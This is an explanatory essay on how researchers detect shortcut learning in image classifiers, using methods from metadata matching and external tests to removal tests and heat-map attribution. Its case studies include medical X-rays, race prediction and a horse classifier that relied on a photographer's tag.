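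An image with a clean background can still have an artefact that covers the whole picture. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each test a data set for one such property. An AUC significantly different from 0.5 counts as evidence of a shortcut. In COVIDx, an early public collection of chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, both sharpness and contrast separated the positive from the negative cases. Neither did so in three collections curated by medical professionals, which rules out these two shortcuts in those collections but doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

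### Matching the classes

When the classes differ in age, scanner or another recorded variable, investigators can choose test cases so that the classes match on it. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019) for a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. They also had five patient variables, including age, body mass index and whether the patient had recently fallen, and a set of hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order. The hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

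For each of the 207 test X-rays with a fracture, the team then picked the most similar X-ray without one. With randomly chosen comparison cases, the image model's AUC was 0.77. Matching on age and sex lowered it only to 0.76. Matching on all the patient variables lowered it to 0.67, and adding the hospital variables lowered it to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Many teams match only on age and sex, which here would have led them to declare the model sound.

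Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model predicted fracture indirectly, through the other variables. That is a fair reading, but the model had little chance of learning what a fracture looks like. The researchers took a network trained on everyday photographs, left its weights unchanged, condensed its 2,048 outputs for each X-ray into ten numbers, and fitted a simple formula to those numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. They also had only 572 training images with fractures.

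An earlier hip-fracture model by William Gale and colleagues in Australia passed the same test. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison cases, though Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on. Gale's system first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, which removed much of the border, and processed it at a far higher resolution.

Matching can also remove real signal. If doctors mark an order as urgent because the leg is visibly deformed, matching on urgency selects comparison patients who look more like the fracture cases. A fall in the score after matching is a strong warning, but the size of the fall depends on why the matched variable is correlated with the label.

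Researchers also can't match on a variable they haven't thought of. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained ResNet-18 networks, the same design as the fingerprint matcher, on knee X-rays to predict an absurd target, whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) gives the AUCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks used differences such as the X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. The researchers had only marginal success in removing these influences, because a network that could no longer use one pattern would learn another it had not used before.

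The knee X-rays could carry some real information about beer drinking even without an artefact, because men tend to drink more beer than women and to have larger knees. If either knee size or an artefact explains the accuracy, the result doesn't show that beer leaves a mark on the knee.

### Testing on data from another source

An external test uses data from a hospital, laboratory or website that contributed nothing to training, so it is the natural way to expose a recording artefact. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) applied this test to a kind of model that had become common early in the pandemic. Developers had taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another. The name of the source alone therefore predicted the label with an AUC of 1, and a metadata baseline would have exposed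 the problem in minutes.

DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a data set. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH archive. Their network did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They then trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first data set, and the score fell again. The Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region but from separate collections, made at different times and partly in different hospitals.

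A drop in accuracy on external data has other possible causes. The disease may look different there, or the labels may mean something different. X-rays chosen for publication probably show clearer signs of COVID-19 than X-rays of everyone who had a positive laboratory test. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation, counting as positive only the Spanish X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, and the gap in accuracy remained. It also remained with simpler models.

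They directly tested one suspected cue, the markers that label the patient's left or right side. They took one COVID-19-positive and one COVID-19-negative X-ray and swapped the markers between them. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold, significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

Passing an external test is weaker evidence than failing one, because two sources can share an artefact. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 80% of patients with a disease are too ill to leave the ward and have their X-rays taken with a portable scanner, compared with 20% of patients without it. A network that detects only the portable scanner will have an AUC of 0.80 at both hospitals, so it will appear to generalise perfectly. Its AUC will fall to 0.5 if it is tested on portable scans alone.

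DeGrave and colleagues found that several possible shortcuts carried over to new hospitals. There, networks could still detect a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. Patient positioning also differed between the classes in both data sets. Some of the performance that networks kept at the new hospitals was therefore probably spurious too, and the team concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the original score. Medical practice can also create shortcuts that work at every hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube and then miss patients who have not yet received one.

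### The dispute over faces and sexual orientation

The same problem came up in a long debate over photographs of faces. In 2017 Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang reported that a neural network could infer whether someone was gay or straight from pictures on a dating website more accurately than human judges could. One proposed explanation was that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and face shape.

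Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, proposed a more ordinary explanation. Gay and straight people may differ in how often they wear glasses, make-up or facial hair in their pictures, and in the angle from which they photograph themselves, which changes the apparent shape of a face. The critics asked people about their grooming and habits, and eight yes-or-no questions predicted women's sexual orientation with an AUC of 0.70, according to Leuner (2019) in *A Replication Study*. This is effectively a metadata baseline. It shows that presentation could account for much of such a score, but not that the network used it.

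Critics also questioned the age matching. Kosinski and Wang had randomly removed some users to give the two groups similar ages, and *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* reports the objection that this let the researchers make choices that could affect the result.

In a later *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang answer doubts about the study's finding by citing two successful replications on independently collected data, by Leuner and by Wang (2022). Leuner repeated both original methods, a neural network and a model based on measurements of facial shape, on 20,910 new photographs and confirmed that they could predict sexual orientation. He also tested the critics' suggestions and found that changes to a subject's glasses, facial hair or make-up did not alter the predictions, and that head angle was not correlated with orientation.

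Those results count against the particular cues the critics named. But Leuner also trained a model on highly blurred faces, and it too did better than guessing. Blurring removes most of a face's detail but keeps its overall brightness and colours, which depend partly on lighting, clothes and make-up. His photographs also came from dating websites, where people choose how to present themselves, so the replication is an external test with the same suspected confounder. Photographs taken by the researchers, with the same lighting and pose and without glasses or make-up, would be a much better test of whether facial shape is responsible.

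## Removing parts of the input

Leuner's experiment with blurred faces was a removal test, in which investigators take information out of the input and check whether a model can still do the task. If accuracy falls sharply, the missing information probably mattered, but if accuracy holds up, the remaining information must be enough.

Investigators choose what to remove based on the cue they suspect. Masking covers a region with a uniform colour, and cropping keeps only one patch, so both help show where in an image the information lies. Lowering the resolution removes fine detail. A low-pass filter does too, leaving only broad shapes and shading, while a high-pass filter leaves only edges and fine grain. The fingerprint team's orientation and minutiae maps also removed specific types of information.

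### Testing the original network or training a new one

After masking part of every image, an investigator can test the original network on the masked images or train a new network on them. The choice can greatly change the result. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. It classified 76.68% of intact test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on equally damaged photographs classified 63.53% correctly.

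The remaining tenth of the pixels evidently contained most of the information needed for the task. The original network failed because its training included no such images, so its failure is poor evidence about which pixels it normally uses.

Retraining removes that problem, but it tests a different network. If the museum painted every wing case in its beetle photographs the same grey and trained a new network, that network could learn to use antenna length instead and score about 96%. The curator might then report that colour hardly matters, although the original network depends on it for nearly every answer.

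Investigators therefore still need to test the fixed model. They can make the test fairer by filling the gap with plausible content instead of flat grey. They can also remove random regions of the same size for comparison, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches between X-rays. If removing the suspected region causes a much larger drop than removing random ones, the strangeness of the edited images probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

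Hooker and colleagues built a benchmark called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to score methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance, usually to draw a heat map. The investigator replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, for example the top 30%, with the average colour, then trains five new networks on the altered images. A ranking is better if it lowers accuracy more than removing the same number of random pixels does. On ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, the three basic ranking methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two methods that combine many noisy versions of a ranking, did far better.

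The researchers defend retraining with an artificial data set in which each example has 16 numbers, only four of them informative about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the other 12 numbers first. A model that was not retrained lost accuracy quickly as they removed those 12, so the ranking looked good. Retrained models lost no accuracy until the researchers started removing the four informative numbers.

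The fixed-model result was correct about that model, though Hooker and colleagues treat it as a mistake. The data formula adds one large random disturbance, at varying strengths, to all 16 numbers. Twelve of them don't predict the label, but a fitted model still relies on them because it can use them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four.

ROAR's developers concede that it evaluates a different model from the one that produced the ranking. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same point and describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a data set. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR scores also have a persistent bias linked to blurriness.

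### Recognising race in chest X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that ordinary networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do themselves. Using three large collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University), the team trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, categories it treats as social rather than biological. On new X-rays from the collection they were trained on, the main networks had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. On the other two collections, the AUCs were 0.91 to 0.98, or up to 0.99 according to the paper's abstract.

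The patient records could not account for this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels alone gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. The image networks also did about as well on X-rays with no abnormal findings as on the rest. However, training on data with an equal distribution of diseases gave an AUC of only 0.75, a drop that the article does not discuss. Balancing the diseases may have left too few images to learn from, but visible disease may also matter more than the results from disease labels suggest.

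The team then used filters to remove information from the images. An image can be described as a sum of waves, from broad ones that rise and fall once across the picture to fine ones that alternate every few pixels. A filter's diameter sets the cut-off between the waves it keeps and those it removes. If the diameter is counted in the usual way, a low-pass filter of diameter 10 keeps waves that repeat at most five times across the image, and a high-pass filter of diameter 100 keeps those that repeat more than 50 times.

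| Change to the images | Result | New network trained? |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | High AUC until the diameter fell to about 10 | Yes |
| High-pass filter | High AUC up to diameter 100 | Yes |
| Keep only one ninth of the image | Almost as good as the whole image in most cases | Yes |
| Remove any one ninth | Little change | Not stated |
| Lower the resolution | Above 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels or more, and above chance even at 4 × 4 | Not stated |
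| Clip the brightest areas, such as bone | About 0.95 for Black patients | Not stated |
| Add noise | 0.74 to 0.80 | Not stated |
| Blur | 0.64 to 0.72 | Not stated |
| Keep only the lungs, or only the rest | Both worse than the whole image, the lungs more so | Not stated |
| Cover the regions that heat maps marked | A drop, but to no lower than 0.67 | Not stated |

The high-pass result is the most striking, because the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Either fine grain or coarse shapes alone are enough to predict race. Because these tests used new networks, they don't show which of the two the original network uses. Gichoya and colleagues infer from the lung tests that the network probably combined information from all parts of the image, but a network trained on whole images might equally use one part and ignore the rest.

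The gaps in the table's last column make some of the figures hard to interpret. Blurring is a kind of low-pass filtering, yet blurred images gave much lower AUCs than most of the filtered ones. The blur may have been very strong, or the team may have tested the original network without retraining it on blurred images. Similarly, the figure of 0.67 measures how much information about race lies outside the marked regions only if the team retrained the network. Otherwise, the unfamiliar blank areas may have caused part of the drop, and there may be more information outside the marked regions than the figure suggests.

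Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate any specific image feature behind the predictions.

### Why redundancy defeats removal

A cue that appears in many parts of the input is hard to find by removing one part at a time. A network that uses several copies of the cue still has the others after one is removed. Even if the network used only one copy, a network retrained without it can learn to use another.

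A rough calculation shows how little a removal test can reveal. Suppose the scores of two groups of patients follow bell curves of equal width, with their averages *d* standard deviations apart. The AUC is then

AUC = Φ( d / √2 ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUC of 0.98 requires a *d* of about 2.9. If nine patches of the image each contributed separate evidence of equal strength, *d* would grow with the square root of the number of patches. One patch alone would have a *d* of 0.97 and an AUC of about 0.75. Removing one patch and keeping eight would lower the AUC only from 0.98 to about 0.97, so the investigator would conclude that no patch mattered, although all nine contributed equally.

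In the X-rays, performance with a single patch was usually almost as good as with the whole image, and far better than 0.75. The patches must therefore mostly repeat the same information, so removing one should matter even less than in the calculation. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing more and more of the input and watching for a sudden fall in performance, which would happen when the last copy of the information is removed. This works if the copies occupy a limited part of the image, but if every patch contains one, performance won't fall suddenly until little of the image is left.

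A single property of an image can repeat the same information across many regions. The direction of the X-ray beam changes the apparent size of the heart and the position of the shoulder blades, and the exposure changes the brightness everywhere. Masking regions cannot identify such a property, because every region contains some trace of it.

Removal is more useful when the information is concentrated. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* tested networks that recognised race from MRI scans of the heart. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images but fell when they cropped the images tightly around it. Heat maps highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts. These tests show that most of the information lies outside the heart, but not which cue the networks used.

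### How much X-ray settings explain

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that their networks used differences in how hospitals take X-rays, because accuracy held up from one hospital to another. They added that patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had X-rays taken in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". But hospitals can share a practice, such as taking X-rays from front to back when patients are too ill to stand and from back to front otherwise. If one racial group has more front-to-back X-rays everywhere, the direction predicts race at every hospital.

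W. Lotter examined technical settings such as the view in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites the study as showing that these settings are major contributors to race detection.

The view cannot be the whole explanation. If a fraction *p* of one group and *q* of another have front-to-back X-rays, the view alone gives an AUC of

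½ (1 + p − q).

If the shares were 70% and 50%, for example, the result would be 0.60. To reach 0.97, the shares would have to differ by 94 percentage points. Several settings together could do better than the view alone, so holding the settings fixed is a more useful test.

*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) used only X-rays from one make and model of machine. Networks that saw the whole image separated Black patients from White ones with an AUC of 0.99, whether or not the researchers also fixed the tube voltage and exposure. The machine was a mobile unit, which hospitals use almost entirely for front-to-back X-rays, so the view was probably nearly constant too. A network can evidently recognise race without differences in these settings, but one trained on mixed X-rays may still use those differences if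 they are the easiest cue to extract.

Burns and colleagues also removed all spatial information from the images. For each X-ray, they kept only the percentage of pixels at each of 255 shades of grey, and they trained new models on those percentages. Most AUCs were between about 0.6 and 0.7. The main AUC reported in the paper is 0.77, but the results table lists an accuracy of 68.5% for the same model. A neural network trained on the same data and task had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.684, so the authors may have swapped the first model's AUC and accuracy.

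Even this modest signal may come partly from differences between hospitals. The neural network distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.612 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.625 on the other hospitals' images combined, but 0.692 on all the images together. Black patients accounted for about a fifth of the MIMIC-CXR images in this comparison and nearly half of the others. A model that recognised an image's source could therefore use it to improve its predictions, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network could.

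The 0.99 on X-rays from one machine is hard to reconcile with *RadDiff* (2026), which concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction in medical imaging. Its method describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. *RadDiff* compared White and Asian patients whose race a classifier had predicted with more than 95% confidence, whereas Burns and colleagues compared Black patients with White patients or with everyone else. The cues may differ between those comparisons, and a difference between two sets is only a candidate cue, which the classifier may not use.

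For brain MRI, the evidence points more towards anatomy. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, separated each scan into an anatomical image and a set of numbers describing its contrast, which depends on the scanner and its settings. They trained new networks on each to tell Black from White participants. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for the two groups and is 0.5 for guessing. Across three data sets, it was 0.93 from anatomy, 0.91 from the raw scans and 0.68 from contrast.

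Models trained on one data set and tested on another still scored at least 0.82 using anatomy, while those using contrast scored 0.53 or less in four of the six combinations. The separation was imperfect, since a simple model could still identify the scanner and protocol from the anatomical images 42.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. Scanner settings may therefore have contributed to the anatomical result, though a cue tied to particular scanners would be unlikely to carry over so well between data sets.

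None of these studies reports what percentage of the X-ray result settings explain. Settings probably contribute where they differ between groups, but a network can do nearly as well when the main ones are constant. Nobody has identified what the network uses in that case.

### Whether disease networks use race

Gichoya and colleagues end with a stronger claim, that medical AI models appear to use their ability to recognise race and so produce different health outcomes. They did not test this, because they trained their networks to predict race, whereas the models hospitals might use are trained to find disease.

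Sutariya and Petersen describe earlier work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, in which race was about as easy to predict from the internal values of a network trained on everyday photographs as from those of disease networks. This suggests that the disease networks had learned little or no racial shortcut. In a similar test, Sutariya and Petersen trained a small classifier to predict race from the internal values of a disease network trained on MIMIC-CXR, leaving the network's weights unchanged. The classifier's AUC was 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert, far below the scores of networks trained to predict race.

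They also tried to lower those figures by removing parts of the X-rays before training the disease network.

| Input to the disease network | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Disease AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Box around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Lungs only, rest masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend the box, which hardly affects diagnosis. The evidence that it removes racial information is weak, because the AUC for race on MIMIC-CXR did not fall. The lower AUC on CheXpert may mean only that the small classifier, which was trained on MIMIC-CXR, transferred less well.

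### Setting two cues against each other

When several cues support the same answer, removing one may not change a classifier's output, even if the classifier uses that cue. A cue-conflict test instead presents cues that support different answers. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2019 to find out whether image networks rely on shape or texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) explains that they used style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another, to combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. For example, one picture has the shape of an aeroplane and the texture of a clock. The test leaves the network unchanged, and the network's answer shows which cue had more influence.

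The usual score is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where the two counts are the pictures that the network classified by shape and by texture. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture in 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). The formula leaves out pictures on which the network chooses neither. A network that goes by shape on 150 of 1,000 pictures, by texture on 350 and by neither on 500 has a shape bias of 0.30. So does a network that goes by shape on 300 and by texture on 700, though it was far better at recognising the pictures.

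The pictures also don't separate the cues cleanly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* points out that the "texture" still contains colours, contours and parts of silhouettes, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows more examples where it contains shape. A network that outputs "clock" may therefore be responding to part of a clock's outline.

Background texture also affects shape bias scores. *Visual Anagrams* reports that masking the texture outside the object raised the shape bias of ordinary networks by as much as training on stylised pictures had raised it on the standard test. Changing the test pictures thus had about the same effect as changing the networks, so a score from the standard test is weak evidence of how much a network relies on texture in ordinary photographs.

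Training can change how much a network relies on shape, whatever the right figure is for the older networks. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that a training schedule modelled on how human sight develops produces networks that rely mainly on shape.

Investigators can also look for existing images in which cues conflict, which avoids feeding the network strange ones. Suppose front-to-back X-rays are more common among Black patients than White patients in the training data. In a test set of Black patients' back-to-front X-rays and White patients' front-to-back ones, the view would predict the wrong race, while the other cues would still predict the right one. If the original network's AUC were much lower on this set than on patients who all had the same view, that would be good evidence that it relies on the view, provided the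 chosen patients were otherwise similar.

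## Heat maps of where the model looks

An attribution map scores each part of one input by its contribution to the network's output, usually shown as colours over the picture. Investigators can draw one without first suspecting a particular cue, as they must before removing a cue or setting it against another. Drawing the map doesn't change the network, so it describes the original model rather than a retrained one. However, the common methods each measure a different kind of contribution.

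### The plain gradient

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented the simplest map, which shows, for each pixel, how fast the score for a class changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter. This rate is called the gradient. One backward pass through the network, much like those used in training, computes it for every pixel.

The gradient answers the question "Which pixels would change the score most if they changed a little?" An investigator usually wants to know which pixels produced the score, and the two can come apart. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network with a single input,

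f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* does, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map assigns *x* zero importance, although *x* produced the whole output. The same can happen in an image network when a picture contains more than enough evidence for a class.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat spot by measuring the gradient along a whole path. They start from a baseline, an input *x′* that stands for the absence of evidence and is usually a black image, and blend it gradually into the real picture *x*. The score for pixel *i* is

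IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

where *F* is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. In words, it is the change in the pixel multiplied by the average gradient along the way. In practice the software averages 20 to 300 steps. The method answers the question "How much of the difference in output between the baseline and this picture does each pixel account for?", and the scores always add up to that difference.

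For example, suppose a network takes a picture with two pixels and outputs the smaller value, F = min(x₁, x₂). Let the picture be (1, 3) and the baseline be (0, 0). The pixels along the path are α and 3α, so x₁ is always the smaller. Raising x₁ slightly raises the output by the same amount, while raising x₂ doesn't change it. The scores are therefore (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 for x₁ and (3 − 0) × 0 = 0 for x₂.

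With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ already has its final value and scores 0. As x₂ rises from 0 to 3, the output rises only until x₂ reaches 1, a third of the way along, so x₂ scores 3 × 1/3 = 1. Changing only the baseline has moved all the credit from x₁ to x₂.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline for which the network's score is close to zero, but more than one image may meet that condition. The choice matters most for pixels that equal the baseline, because their attribution is always zero. A map drawn against a black baseline therefore never highlights a black region. Zech's pneumonia network could distinguish hospitals partly by the metal tokens in the corners of the X-rays. If a network also used an empty black corner as evidence that an X-ray came from a hospital that puts its token elsewhere, this map would not show it.

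### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who produced it together. For an image, each pixel starts at its baseline value, and the pixels switch to their real values one at a time. A pixel's score is the change in the model's output when that pixel switches, averaged over every possible order.

In the two-pixel example with a baseline of (0, 0), the pixel that switches first changes nothing, because the other is still 0, and the pixel that switches second raises the output to 1. Each pixel goes second in one of the two orders, so each scores 1/2, whereas integrated gradients gave x₁ everything. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the popular version, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and proved that it is the only solution of its type with certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and colleagues proved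 that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Both proofs can be correct because they start from different requirements, and Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either answer in this example is "somewhat subjective".

The pixels of a 100 × 100 image can be switched in 10,000! possible orders, so nobody computes the exact Shapley values. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the standard approximation assumes that the features are independent and the model is linear, but neighbouring pixels are correlated and deep networks are nonlinear. Images with only some of their pixels switched are also unlike anything in the training data, which raises the same doubt as masking does.

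Readers should also check which network produced the values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes an older form, Shapley regression values, which are computed by retraining the model on every subset of the features. They therefore don't measure how much the original model relies on each feature.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Guo and colleagues used on their fingerprint matcher, works on the network's last convolutional layer. This layer contains a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the picture one learned pattern appears. *Grad-CAM* (2016) gives each grid *k* a weight, the average gradient of the class score over the grid's cells, and then adds up the weighted grids:

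w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂F/∂A^k_ij,  map = max(0, Σ_k w_k A^k).

Here A^k_ij is the value in one cell of grid *k*, and *Z* is the number of cells. If a grid responds to wheels, and stronger responses would raise the score for "car", that grid gets a positive weight and the map highlights the places with wheels. The map shows where the patterns that favour the class are.

The maximum in the formula discards evidence against the class. The map is also coarse. On a picture 224 pixels wide, a 7 × 7 grid gives one score to each block of 32 × 32 pixels, so the smooth blob on the screen is mostly interpolation. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) points out that Grad-CAM, like the plain gradient, can miss evidence where the gradient vanishes.

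### The photographer's tag

The best-known success of attribution maps was revealing that a horse classifier relied on a photographer's tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The two were about equally good at recognising horses, with average precisions of 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100.

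The researchers drew maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward from the output score to the pixels, dividing the score among the units of each layer in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit's share is 10, and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 7.5 and 2.5.

The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map of one horse picture was brightest in the lower left corner, where there was a small source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and hardly any other pictures did. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

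Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These tests, which left the classifiers unchanged, confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, as the heat map had suggested. The tag can't explain the whole score, since four-fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. Many of those show riding competitions, and the maps suggest that the classifier also used the wooden hurdles.

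The same classifier relied on the water at the bottom of the picture to recognise boats. Its maps gave negative scores to people and even to boats that hid the water. It labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane.

### Sorting thousands of maps

A single map describes a single picture, and nobody can study thousands of them closely. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps:

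1. Draw an LRP map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, such as 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the few others it most resembles, which turns the collection into a network of links.
4. Estimate how many separate groups the links form. The calculation produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues, and the number of zeros in it equals the number of completely disconnected groups. Real groups are rarely disconnected, so investigators look for a few values near zero followed by a jump.
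5. Inspect examples from each group.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horses into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles, tags in upright pictures and tags in wide pictures. It also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through maps of all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced plain blue bands, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

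A person still had to look at SpRAy's groups and recognise a tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues go too far when they write that it summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". SpRAy also groups cues by location. One tag made two groups because it sits in different places in upright and wide pictures, and two different cues in the same place could end up in a single group.

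With many classes, even the groups are too numerous to inspect. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) ranks the classes by how cleanly their maps separate, so that investigators can start with the most suspicious ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used handwritten digits in which half of the zeros were red and all the other digits were white. The maps of the zeros formed two groups, which the study interprets as recognition by colour and by shape. Knowing the colours in advance made the groups much easier to name.

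### A place is not a cue

The horse tag was easy to name because it was a distinct object with nothing else around it. The fingerprint matcher's deltas were harder to interpret because several possible cues were in the same place. The same problem would arise if a network predicted a patient's sex from photographs of the retina and its heat maps highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the nerve leaves the eye. The network might rely on the disc's colour, its size, the sharpness of its edge or the vessels that cross it.

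Some cues don't correspond to any particular region of an image. Bender and colleagues point out that attribution methods can miss a network's sensitivity to the colour balance of a picture, or to the scale or position of an object. The methods also cannot highlight the absence of a feature. If a classifier labels a face "male" because there is no lipstick, the heat map would at best highlight the lips, and the investigator would probably conclude that their shape matters.

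### Maps of networks with random weights

A heat map should depend on the network it is meant to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrawing the maps each time. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training examples but could only guess on new ones. In both cases the network contains no useful information about the classes, so a map that stays the same can't be showing such information.

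| Method | What happened as the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient multiplied by input | The signs of the scores changed at once, but the object's outline stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | The map hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the picture cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps that hardly changed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. Integrated gradients shows an outline for a different reason: its formula multiplies by each pixel's own value, so the image remains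 visible even when the gradients are noise.

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, objected in *A Note about* (2018) to a shorter paper by Adebayo and three of the same colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). That paper had dropped the signs of the scores before comparing maps, so evidence for a class and evidence against it looked the same. It had also included black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical handwritten digit and score zero for any network. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. If two random maps are zero in the same half of their entries, the correlation already exceeds 0.8.

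When the signs were restored, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps fell to zero. Without signs, and using only the non-black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4, which is also the correlation between the two results of multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers.

In their longer paper, Adebayo and colleagues report the comparison both with and without signs, and they agree that the signed scores change at once. The remaining dispute is about how people interpret the maps. An analyst who sees the outline of a bird will probably think that the network recognised the bird, whatever the signs are. Sundararajan and Taly accept that such displays need more work and say they have not shown the maps to be trustworthy.

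Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made a different objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so the correct map of a trained network and the map of a random one may both highlight the digit. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. One task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

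The method can therefore respond to what a network has learned. But most investigators work with pictures of a single centred object, such as X-rays or retinal photographs. For these, a map that looks the same for a random network is still not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

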